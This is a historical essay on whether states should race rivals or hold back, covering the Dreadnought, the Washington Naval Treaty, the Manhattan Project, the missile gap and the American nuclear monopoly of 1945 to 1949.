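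Secrecy was the main danger in this policy, because a navy that relies on following its rivals has to know quickly what they are building. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by Seligmann, describes reports that reached London in early 1909 that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable, and that materials for ships due to be started in April 1909 were already being assembled in November 1908. The fear was exaggerated, since one early contract was meant to keep a Danzig shipyard from laying off workers.

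Brooks thought that one more step in the older style would have delayed the race without weakening Britain. Ross objects that Brooks leaves out the battlecruisers. Once Britain had ordered those, with their uniform heavy guns and high speed, it made little sense to go on building slow battleships with mixed guns. Two years of delay could indeed have meant eight ships of a type the navy expected to abandon, since it reckoned that it needed four large armoured ships a year.

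Britain could have reduced that cost by ordering fewer ships while it waited. This had become safer by the time Portsmouth laid the Dreadnought's keel in October 1905, because two of the fleets Britain had long measured itself against were much less of a threat. Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, and Japan had destroyed most of Russia's main fleet at Tsushima in May 1905. Fisher's stockpile also suggests how Britain might have prepared while waiting. With a finished design and with guns and armour in store, it could have answered a foreign dreadnought about as quickly as it built its own. On balance, waiting seems the better policy, though how much better depends on how soon Germany would have started building dreadnoughts if Britain had not gone first, which nobody can know.

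### Did the ship cause the race?

The Dreadnought is hard to blame for German naval ambition, which came first. Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain treat Germany as an equal, and he had the laws to build it by 1900. Germany adopted the new type of ship within its existing programme in 1906, at three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four. Britain's massive response came in 1909. Huntington defines an arms race as both sides building against each other. By that definition, the race began several years after the German build-up did and had more to do with the 1908 law than with the Dreadnought.

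Historians disagree about how much Germany mattered to Britain before that. Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, presented Fisher's reforms as preparation for a German challenge. From the 1980s onwards, Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert instead emphasised the shortage of money, the fast French and Russian cruisers that threatened British trade, and Fisher's hopes for battlecruisers and submarines. Bönker agrees with them about the early years, and argues that Britain's focus shifted to Germany after 1906.

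Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?*, rejects the revisionist view. He points out that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that Russia could hardly be the main threat after losing its fleet. Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, and he says all of them faced Germany across the North Sea. This is strong evidence of what the later ships were for, but weaker evidence of Fisher's intentions in 1904. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and neither answer implies that the Dreadnought caused German expansion.

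The Dreadnought changed the form of the race, and Seligmann gives the best reason to think this helped Britain. Tirpitz had planned to compete on numbers. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and he thought Britain could neither pay for that many nor crew them. Britain built more ships and also made each new class larger, faster and better armed, which raised the price of every German ship. Germany had a smaller naval budget and a parliament that resisted new taxes, and it also had to rebuild docks and a canal to fit the larger ships.

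British governments also struggled to pay. The cabinet split over the cost of new dreadnoughts in 1908 and 1909, and the budget that funded them set off a constitutional crisis when the House of Lords rejected it. But they eventually found the money, and Bönker concludes that the race was decided almost as soon as it started. By 1912 Germany was giving its army priority and offering to accept British superiority at sea in return for a promise of neutrality. Britain refused because it already had that superiority and saw no reason to make a concession for it.

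Britain had won the race by about 1912, if winning means keeping a fleet that Germany could not match. Germany ended up well short even of Tirpitz's goal of a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. But Britain owed this mainly to its taxes and shipyards, which it would have had without going first, and winning did not end the competition. Tirpitz would not admit defeat, talks on limiting the fleets failed, and both countries were still building in 1914. Bönker thinks that losing the race fed a panic among German leaders about their country's future, which contributed to the risks they took in July 1914, though he does not think the race caused the war. During the war, German battleships never broke British control of the sea, but German submarines came much closer to defeating Britain by sinking the merchant ships that brought its food.

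### The building race that a treaty stopped

A second battleship race seemed to be under way soon after the First World War. The United States was carrying out a 1916 programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan planned eight of each, and in 1921 Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers to keep up. Many people expected all three navies to keep building.

The naval powers stopped the battleship race by treaty. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap most of the large warships his country was building and naming the British and Japanese ships that should go too. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. New battleships could displace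 no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could build them only to replace ships twenty years old. Two days after the signing, the American navy struck the unfinished battleship Washington from its list, and it later sank the hull as a target. In 1924 the Japanese Satsuma was also sunk as a target, and the American South Carolina was scrapped.

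Several conditions made the agreement possible. After the First World War, voters wanted peace and lower taxes. Battleships were also easy to monitor, because nobody could hide one for the two or three years it spent in a shipyard, so rivals would have had time to respond if a government broke the treaty. The other powers had a reason to settle because the United States could afford to outbuild them if the talks failed, and the United States had a reason to settle because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

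Japan at first rejected its lower ratio, but accepted it after the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, a larger American fleet would have found it hard to attack Japan, so the promise eased the security dilemma in a way that a limit on ships alone could not.

The limits on battleships held for almost fifteen years. Competition continued in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for them. A 1930 treaty signed in London covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then a faction in the Japanese navy was campaigning against the treaty system, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the great powers returned to unrestricted building before the Second World War.

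A government that had treated the race of the 1920s as inevitable would have been wrong for about fifteen years, although a race did eventually come. But the case doesn't entirely favour holding back. Hughes could offer to scrap American ships because the United States had already started building them, and the threat to finish them helped bring Britain and Japan to an agreement.

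## How often was the feared rival not racing at all?

Atomic laboratories and missile sites are easier to hide than battleships, so a government can be badly wrong about whether its rival is racing. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that the United States twice began a crash programme against a rival that had decided not to run one. The first was the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and the second was the missile build-up of the late 1950s. Both cases concern p, the chance that the rival will race if left alone. Belfield relies mainly on two books, one of them a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time. Declassified records and later research support the outline of this account but change some important details.

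### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, and many physicists elsewhere believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead in developing a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Several people who pressed the American and British governments to act, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were Jewish refugees who knew German science well. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941.

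The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German effort. Compton assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and might have started sooner. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for speeding up the American work.

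By then the German army had lost interest. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes how army officials reviewed the uranium research in the winter of 1941–42, after the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. They concluded that Germany could not make a bomb in time to affect the war, and handed the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, told the armaments minister Albert Speer and a military delegation that he doubted a bomb was feasible. Belfield adds that the Germans expected it to take three or four years and needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Speer continued the research on a modest scale and put his money into the V-2 rocket, which cost about 200 times as much as the uranium project.

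Historians disagree about how close Germany came to building a bomb. Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began to invest on an industrial scale. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that Germany had no bomb programme to abandon, because none of its scientists had worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had done this in a few days in 1940. Popp and colleagues still think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 with an all-out effort begun by about mid-1940, though the odds would have been poor. A sensible government therefore had reason to worry in 1940, but if Popp and colleagues are right about the timing, the danger had largely passed before Compton wrote that memo.

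German scientists, who risked losing their exemption from service at the front, used the same fear to protect their own work. They warned officials that the Americans, with far greater resources, were apparently working on a bomb.

### What the Allies knew, and who left

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. It could trace Heisenberg's movements too easily, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that the Americans could not safely accept it as final while "definite possibilities" remained.

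German physicists also published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, as Popp and colleagues note, which suggests that many of them had time for work other than a bomb. Peierls and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the German journals in August 1942 and found little to alarm them. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, pointed out a German paper whose authors seemed far behind, though he warned that it might be a deception.

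Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen in February 1944 that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. That November the scientific head of Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have doubted this until the spring of 1945.

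Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave once it was clear there was no race. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed on in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

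Rotblat later asked colleagues who had shared his original motive why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But he thought only a minority of scientists worried about such questions, and most were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's explanation, given forty years later, and he had not been free to discuss the matter at the time. Security officers had compiled a false dossier that made him out to be a spy. Their chief admitted it was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

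The Manhattan Project continued for about eighteen months after British intelligence had dismissed the threat that justified it, a German bomb. By the end its target was Japan, which had no serious bomb programme either.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Soviet Union was even harder to observe than wartime Germany. At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stands in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least twenty, which implied a fleet of up to forty. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American analysts then overestimated Soviet heavy bomber production until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons. Belfield reports that the United States meanwhile expanded its bomber force to more than 2,500.

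The next scare concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that ICBMs were in mass production. American planners feared that a few hundred could destroy most of their bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg was then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of this thinking. He and another young analyst did not bother to join its generous pension plan, because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

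The table compares three American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts established later. Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history.

| | Forecast of February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
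| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | none given | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that the June 1961 estimate was exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The declassified figures show that analysts corrected their estimates more slowly. Their June estimate was still 50 to 100, and in September they still allowed for as many as 25. On the September figures, the United States was ahead by between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the ten-to-one ratio is clear only with hindsight. But the Soviet Union had never been ahead, at least in the number of ICBMs deployed.

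Several new sources corrected the error. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. The following spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Analysts also learned that the Soviets were testing a second type of ICBM. The first type was reliable, but it was huge and burned a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long.

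Belfield says that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958, and Ellsberg took the tiny force as evidence that they were not bent on conquest. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of the September estimate, concludes instead that the Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to field only a few of the clumsy first missiles while they hurried to develop a better one, and that they still wanted several hundred ICBMs. The Soviet Union also already had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. It was therefore still competing, but its policy was closer to waiting while it prepared than to the rapid build-up the Americans mistook it for.

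The correction did not stop the American build-up. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) describes how Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked for a quick way to close the supposed gap as they took office in January 1961. They chose to speed up production of Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch from under water. There was a case for Polaris even without a gap, because an enemy could not easily destroy missiles hidden at sea. The number of missiles on land is harder to justify without a gap. The United States kept adding to them after the September estimate, and by 1967 it had just over a thousand.

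### Why the mistakes lasted

Soviet secrecy made Khrushchev's boasts hard to check, and American secrecy kept doubts from spreading. When the CIA director, Allen Dulles, defended lower forecasts before hostile senators in January 1960, he would not discuss how the agency learned of Soviet test failures. Meanwhile, the Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared with the expert committee that was supposed to assess them. The committee eventually got the list, evaluated about 95 locations, and could confirm only the known test range.

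Money also influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, consistently gave the highest ones. In 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes to that year's estimate and say these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so low figures suited them, yet their forecast was much closer to the truth. Self-interest is therefore a reason to check an estimate, but not enough reason to reject it.

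Groves's reply to the British was worst-case reasoning. Since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, he wanted proof that there was none, and hardly anything short of occupying Germany could have provided it. Air Force officers argued similarly that if nobody could find the Soviet missiles, American intelligence must be missing them. CIA analysts had better evidence. They worked out from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to half a million construction workers, and they saw no trace of activity on that scale.

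According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, analysts of Soviet forces leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed. That would be sensible if Soviet plans were fixed, but the extra weapons were aimed at the Soviet Union, and analysts very rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones.

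Finally, a large project is hard to stop once people have built their careers and hopes around it. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost so much that abandoning it was out of the question. One of Belfield's readers thought this was a separate danger from the original misjudgement, and Belfield agreed that stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one.

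### Did the American build-up create the race it feared?

A government that races against an imaginary programme may provoke a real one. Belfield thinks something like this happened in 1961. On October 17, at a party congress in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin. Four days later the US deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew it was ahead. In Belfield's account, which again follows Ellsberg, the Soviets took the speech as Kennedy's answer and a deliberate humiliation, and responded with two nuclear tests, including the Tsar Bomba of October 30, the largest ever. Belfield suggests that the speech may also have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later, by convincing the Soviet elite that Kennedy was a reckless militarist.

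The part about the Tsar Bomba is almost certainly wrong. Khrushchev had announced a fifty-megaton test for the end of October before Gilpatric spoke, in the same address to the congress that withdrew the ultimatum. The link to Cuba is more plausible but depends on what Soviet leaders privately thought of Kennedy. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, one argument American officials had considered against telling Khrushchev was that he might rush to catch up.

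Soviet ICBM launchers did multiply after the speech, from 38 in mid-1962 to 91 in mid-1963 and, by American estimates, to more than 200 in mid-1964. But the growth to 1963 was already under way. A month before Gilpatric spoke, American analysts had identified new launch complexes under construction and correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963.

The speech and the American build-up could have had more influence on the eventual size of the Soviet force. In September 1961 the analysts thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet settled their goals for the years after 1963, and expected American weapons to affect the decision. The Soviet Union was far behind and the United States had just said so in public, so Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to choose a high number.

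Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, gave the main argument against the popular theory that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, built too much in response, and so drove the Soviets to build more. In a 1976 essay, which appears in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he checked 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had presented from 1962 onwards. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the true figure only twice, and even the top of the range reached it only nine times. The Soviets also kept building after the Americans had stopped adding launchers, and by 1971 they had more launchers than the Americans.

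This is good evidence against a spiral of exaggeration in the 1960s. It doesn't show what effect the earlier exaggeration had, because the forecasts begin just after the belief in a missile gap had collapsed. Also, a country that starts far behind will go on building for years after its rival stops, even if it only wants to catch up. Wohlstetter's better point is that the Soviets kept building after they drew level, towards a force one and a half times the size of the American one. On this evidence the American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger or faster, but the Soviet Union would have built a substantial ICBM force without it. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that a mistaken start creates a race that would not otherwise have happened.

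### Which mistake is more common?

In one of several replies to Belfield's essay, a reader saw hindsight bias in it and argued that leaders who cannot know a rival's intentions should weigh the possible outcomes instead of defaulting to scepticism. In 1939–42 one possible outcome was that Nazi Germany would have the world's only atomic bombs. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, explains why a single case is hard to judge. A general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or only been unlucky.

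This reply is strong under the earlier model. Suppose a German bomb would have done a harm of 100, an American bomb would have halved that harm by deterring its use, and the American project itself did a harm of 5. Starting would then have been right if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%, and many well-informed people in 1941 would have put it much higher. The figure of 5 is doubtful, however, because Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early. Anyone who counts that as a large harm needs a much higher chance of a German bomb to justify starting.

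Belfield accepted most of this, and had already written in the essay that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. The defence justifies starting the project better than continuing it, since by 1944 there was almost no chance of a German bomb. Another reader asked how anybody could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield answered that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all judged a bomb too expensive and too slow to affect the war, so the United States was the exception in rushing to build one.

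The essay was also criticised for concentrating on cases that suited its conclusion. Belfield conceded that two cases chosen because the fear was mistaken cannot show how often such fears are mistaken, and said they were meant as a cautionary tale. The essay gives other examples, including the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew partly from a false belief that the United States would cheat on a ban, but only briefly mentions errors in the other direction.

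The United States badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that at the end of the Second World War American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date. General Groves, who would not believe that Germany had no bomb, predicted that the Soviets would take twenty years, and President Truman thought they would never manage it. They tested a bomb in August 1949. Houghton has since argued that the United States did better against Germany because Groves had central control of atomic intelligence, according to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*. If so, the accuracy of such estimates depends partly on how a government organises its spying, and not only on whether it is inclined to fear the worst.

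Systematic studies do not show that intelligence agencies generally exaggerate rivals' weapons programmes. A researcher writing for the political science site Good Authority found that since the 1960s agencies had underestimated the progress of nuclear programmes ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The false reports of Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a major exception. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the American record as uneven, with errors in both directions.

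These studies mostly measure how far a rival's programme had got, not whether the rival had one at all. On the second question, American analysts have tended to err the other way, predicting that more countries would build nuclear weapons than actually did. An agency can suspect too many countries and still be slow to notice how quickly the real proliferators are moving. To estimate p, a government would need to know how often a rival it feared was racing turned out not to be. Nobody seems to have counted, though Belfield called for a count in 2022.

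## Could the United States have stopped the nuclear race between 1945 and 1949?

After the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and this time the rival it feared really was racing. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet research effort into a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, on August 29, 1949. During those four years, the United States had already won the early race and had good reason to expect a worse one. If an early winner can ever prevent the later race, the United States should have been able to do so then.

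Gentzel argues that the United States might have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb if it had continued to build up its strength. One reader of the post, who had looked into the question, was still unsure but thought it reasonable to say that this may be true. The United States could have used or threatened force, or offered an agreement under which no country would have the bomb.

### The case for a one-sided war

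Some people thought that the United States should fight the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while only the United States had the bomb. Quester (2000), in *Nuclear monopoly*, sets out the argument that if war was coming anyway, an earlier one would do far less harm. A war in the late 1940s would involve only a few primitive atomic bombs, all of them American, while in a later war both sides would have hydrogen bombs, some of them a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

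The first advocate Quester considers is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, an unexpected one because he was on the political left. According to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's book, Russell wanted the United States to threaten war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and was prepared to see it carry out the threat. He wanted to make a nuclear world war impossible, and hoped that a world government would keep it so. Russell later favoured accommodation with the communist countries. The case for a one-sided war disappears once the other side has the bomb, and Quester thinks Russell's change may have been entirely logical.

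Quester also lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, Leo Szilard, General Groves and the air force general Curtis LeMay as advocates of such a war, though he finds that few people argued for it in public.

The earlier inequality shows why the idea attracted serious people. Suppose an early war would kill 30 million people and a later, two-sided one would kill 300 million. The early war would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. Anyone who thought the later war likely could easily believe it would. But the calculation assumes that the early war would kill no more than 30 million people and that its effect would last.

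Military officers often reasoned differently. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how air strategists concluded that the only reliable defence against bombers was to destroy them before they took off. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war, so attacking it first is self-defence. By this definition, almost any hostile power that arms is an aggressor. Soviet officers could have made the same argument about the American bomber force, and they would have had better evidence for it.

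The idea of striking first reached President Truman. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, recommended that the country revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. They told him the decision was political but did not try to discredit the proposal. Truman never adopted it, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

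Two of the boldest public statements in favor of preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

### What the American bombs could have done

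The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The table gives official figures from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs | Combined power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

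Other tables give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. On either count, the arsenal was small in the first years of the Soviet programme, when a threat would have been most useful.

In October 1948 the secretary of defence asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. They assigned the question to six officers, two from each service, under General Hubert Harmon. The war plan at the time called for hitting 70 cities in about 30 days, but the 1948 stockpile held fewer than 70 bombs.

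Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. On that generous assumption they concluded that:

- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30–40%, but not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die, about a tenth of those living in the target cities, and another 4 million would be casualties.
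- The oil industry would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short.
- The attack would not by itself bring surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's control. It would make most Soviet people more willing to fight.
- The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow it later.

The committee still called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending" and wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs agreed with most of the report, but thought the damage would slow Soviet recovery considerably and regarded the psychological findings as informed opinion.

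Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes an emergency plan of December 1949 that shows what might have followed. The planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun Western Europe whatever the bombers did. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944–45. An early war would therefore have done much more harm than the deaths in the 70 cities, because it would have been another world war, fought largely over the countries that the United States wanted to protect.

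Some analysts were less sure that the Soviet system would hold together. The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* noted that all control ran through Moscow and suggested that destroying the city and many of the leaders might lead to complete disintegration and revolution. The intelligence staffs of the State Department and the three services all dissented from the estimate, for various reasons. Harmon's committee may have been too pessimistic, but a government that went to war expecting a Soviet collapse would have risked losing Western Europe if the collapse did not come.

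### Did the monopoly frighten Stalin?

A threat that worked would have been far better than a war. The Berlin blockade is the best evidence on whether one might have worked. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) points out that this directly challenged the only nuclear power less than three years after it had shown that it would use the bomb, and that the Soviets stood firm for nearly a year.

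In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe to signal that the United States might use atomic bombs to defend Western Europe. The air force had not modified these planes to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949 because a Western airlift had kept the city supplied.

Avey argues that a state without nuclear weapons can confront one that has them if it keeps the stakes low enough. Using the bomb can harm even a country with a nuclear monopoly, for example by driving away its allies or destroying what it is fighting for. The weaker side tries not to provoke the stronger one so much that it would accept that harm. Soviet conduct in Berlin fits this account, since they closed the roads and railways but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

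Other scholars think a nuclear advantage is more useful. Avey cites a study by Beardsley and Asal, which found that nuclear states usually prevail, and prevail quickly, in crises against states without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser found instead that nuclear weapons are good at deterring an attack but poor at forcing an opponent to change course. The Berlin blockade fits their view, because the bomb may have helped keep the Soviets from attacking but did not make them reopen the roads.

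Berlin is weaker evidence about whether an open ultimatum would have worked. Holloway notes that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so Berlin only shows that having the bomb and hinting at its use did not coerce Stalin. An ultimatum would have been more frightening, but it would also have demanded far more, because giving up the bomb programme would have left the Soviet Union permanently exposed to similar threats.

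Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to extract concessions, and he had already decided to respond to pressure with "tenacity and steadfastness". At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, American officials hoped the Soviets would be more accommodating but found them more stubborn. In Holloway's view, the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. An American demand to inspect or close his atomic plants would have tested that unwillingness to compromise.

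### Why Washington did not attack

The most direct official answer is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy that Truman ordered after the first Soviet test. It considers war as one of four possible courses and rejects it, arguing that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that they could still take most or all of Eurasia. It adds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just. *NSC 68* allows a first strike only against an attack that is already under way or imminent.

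The same review acknowledges that Washington was unwilling to use its atomic lead to threaten Moscow into agreements, even though the officials who wrote it regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal danger. The review dates from after the American monopoly ended, but the United States still had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union at most a few. If an attack looked inadequate then, it would have looked worse with the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947.

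Quester puts more weight on morality. According to Blackwell, Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Russell had trusted the United States with the bomb because he thought it less imperialistic than other powers, and Quester observes that the same character made Americans unwilling even to consider destroying Soviet cities. But the United States had destroyed Japanese cities in August 1945, so the reluctance seems to have been about starting a war. Once one had begun, American planners expected to use the bomb immediately. It's hard to say whether scruples or the shortage of bombs mattered more, because before 1949 either would have been enough to keep the United States from starting a war.

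The effects of even a successful war might not have lasted. Quester judges that it would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. One reason, given in NSC 68, is that a defeated Soviet Union might soon have produced another hostile dictatorship. Other countries could also have built the bomb, as Britain did in 1952. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to police every country with uranium and good physicists for decades, and presumably to threaten its friends as well. Russell's answer was a world government, but that would still have had to be created after the war was won.

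The advocates of preventive war also thought a later nuclear war was much more likely than it now seems to have been. The Cold War ended without one, which does not prove the chance was small, since the two sides may have been lucky. But anyone who now defends a preventive war in the 1940s has to weigh the certain deaths of millions of people against a later war that did not happen.

### Would a larger build-up have changed this?

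Gentzel proposes more leverage, not war. The United States could in principle have built bombs faster after 1945. If it had reached its 1949 stockpile two years early, Truman would have had roughly the force in 1947 that Harmon's committee assessed, and the committee's officers did not expect that force to bring about surrender. If it had reached its 1950 stockpile three years early, he would have had the force that NSC 68 also described as insufficient.

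Keeping more soldiers would probably have helped the United States more than building more bombs. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the United States demobilised very quickly after the war and came to treat the bomb as a substitute for troops. The Soviet Union kept a large army, and its best answer to an atomic attack was to occupy Western Europe. If the Americans had kept an army there that could stop an invasion, their threats would have been much more credible. This is the most plausible version of Gentzel's suggestion, but it would have meant keeping millions of men in uniform for years when voters wanted them home.

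Stopping the race would also have required urgency that nobody in power felt. Wu finds that American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Truman doubted that they would ever build one, so he had little reason to risk war over it in 1947. A government that wants to use an early lead therefore needs to know roughly when the later race will reach its decisive point, not just that the race is coming.

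The United States kept its lead for some time after the Soviet test. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only in November 1949 and for its third at the end of December. The CIA expected it to have 100 bombs some time in 1953. For a year or two, the United States could therefore have acted with hundreds of bombs against a handful, but it considered doing so and refused. A larger build-up might well have made Western Europe safer and Stalin more careful, but it probably would not have stopped him from getting the bomb unless the United States had also been willing to fight to prevent it.

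### The offer to give up the bomb

The war secretary, Henry Stimson, wanted to approach Moscow early and directly. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of September 1945, he called relations with Russia "virtually dominated by the problem of the atomic bomb". He warned that if the Americans merely went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and might become permanent.

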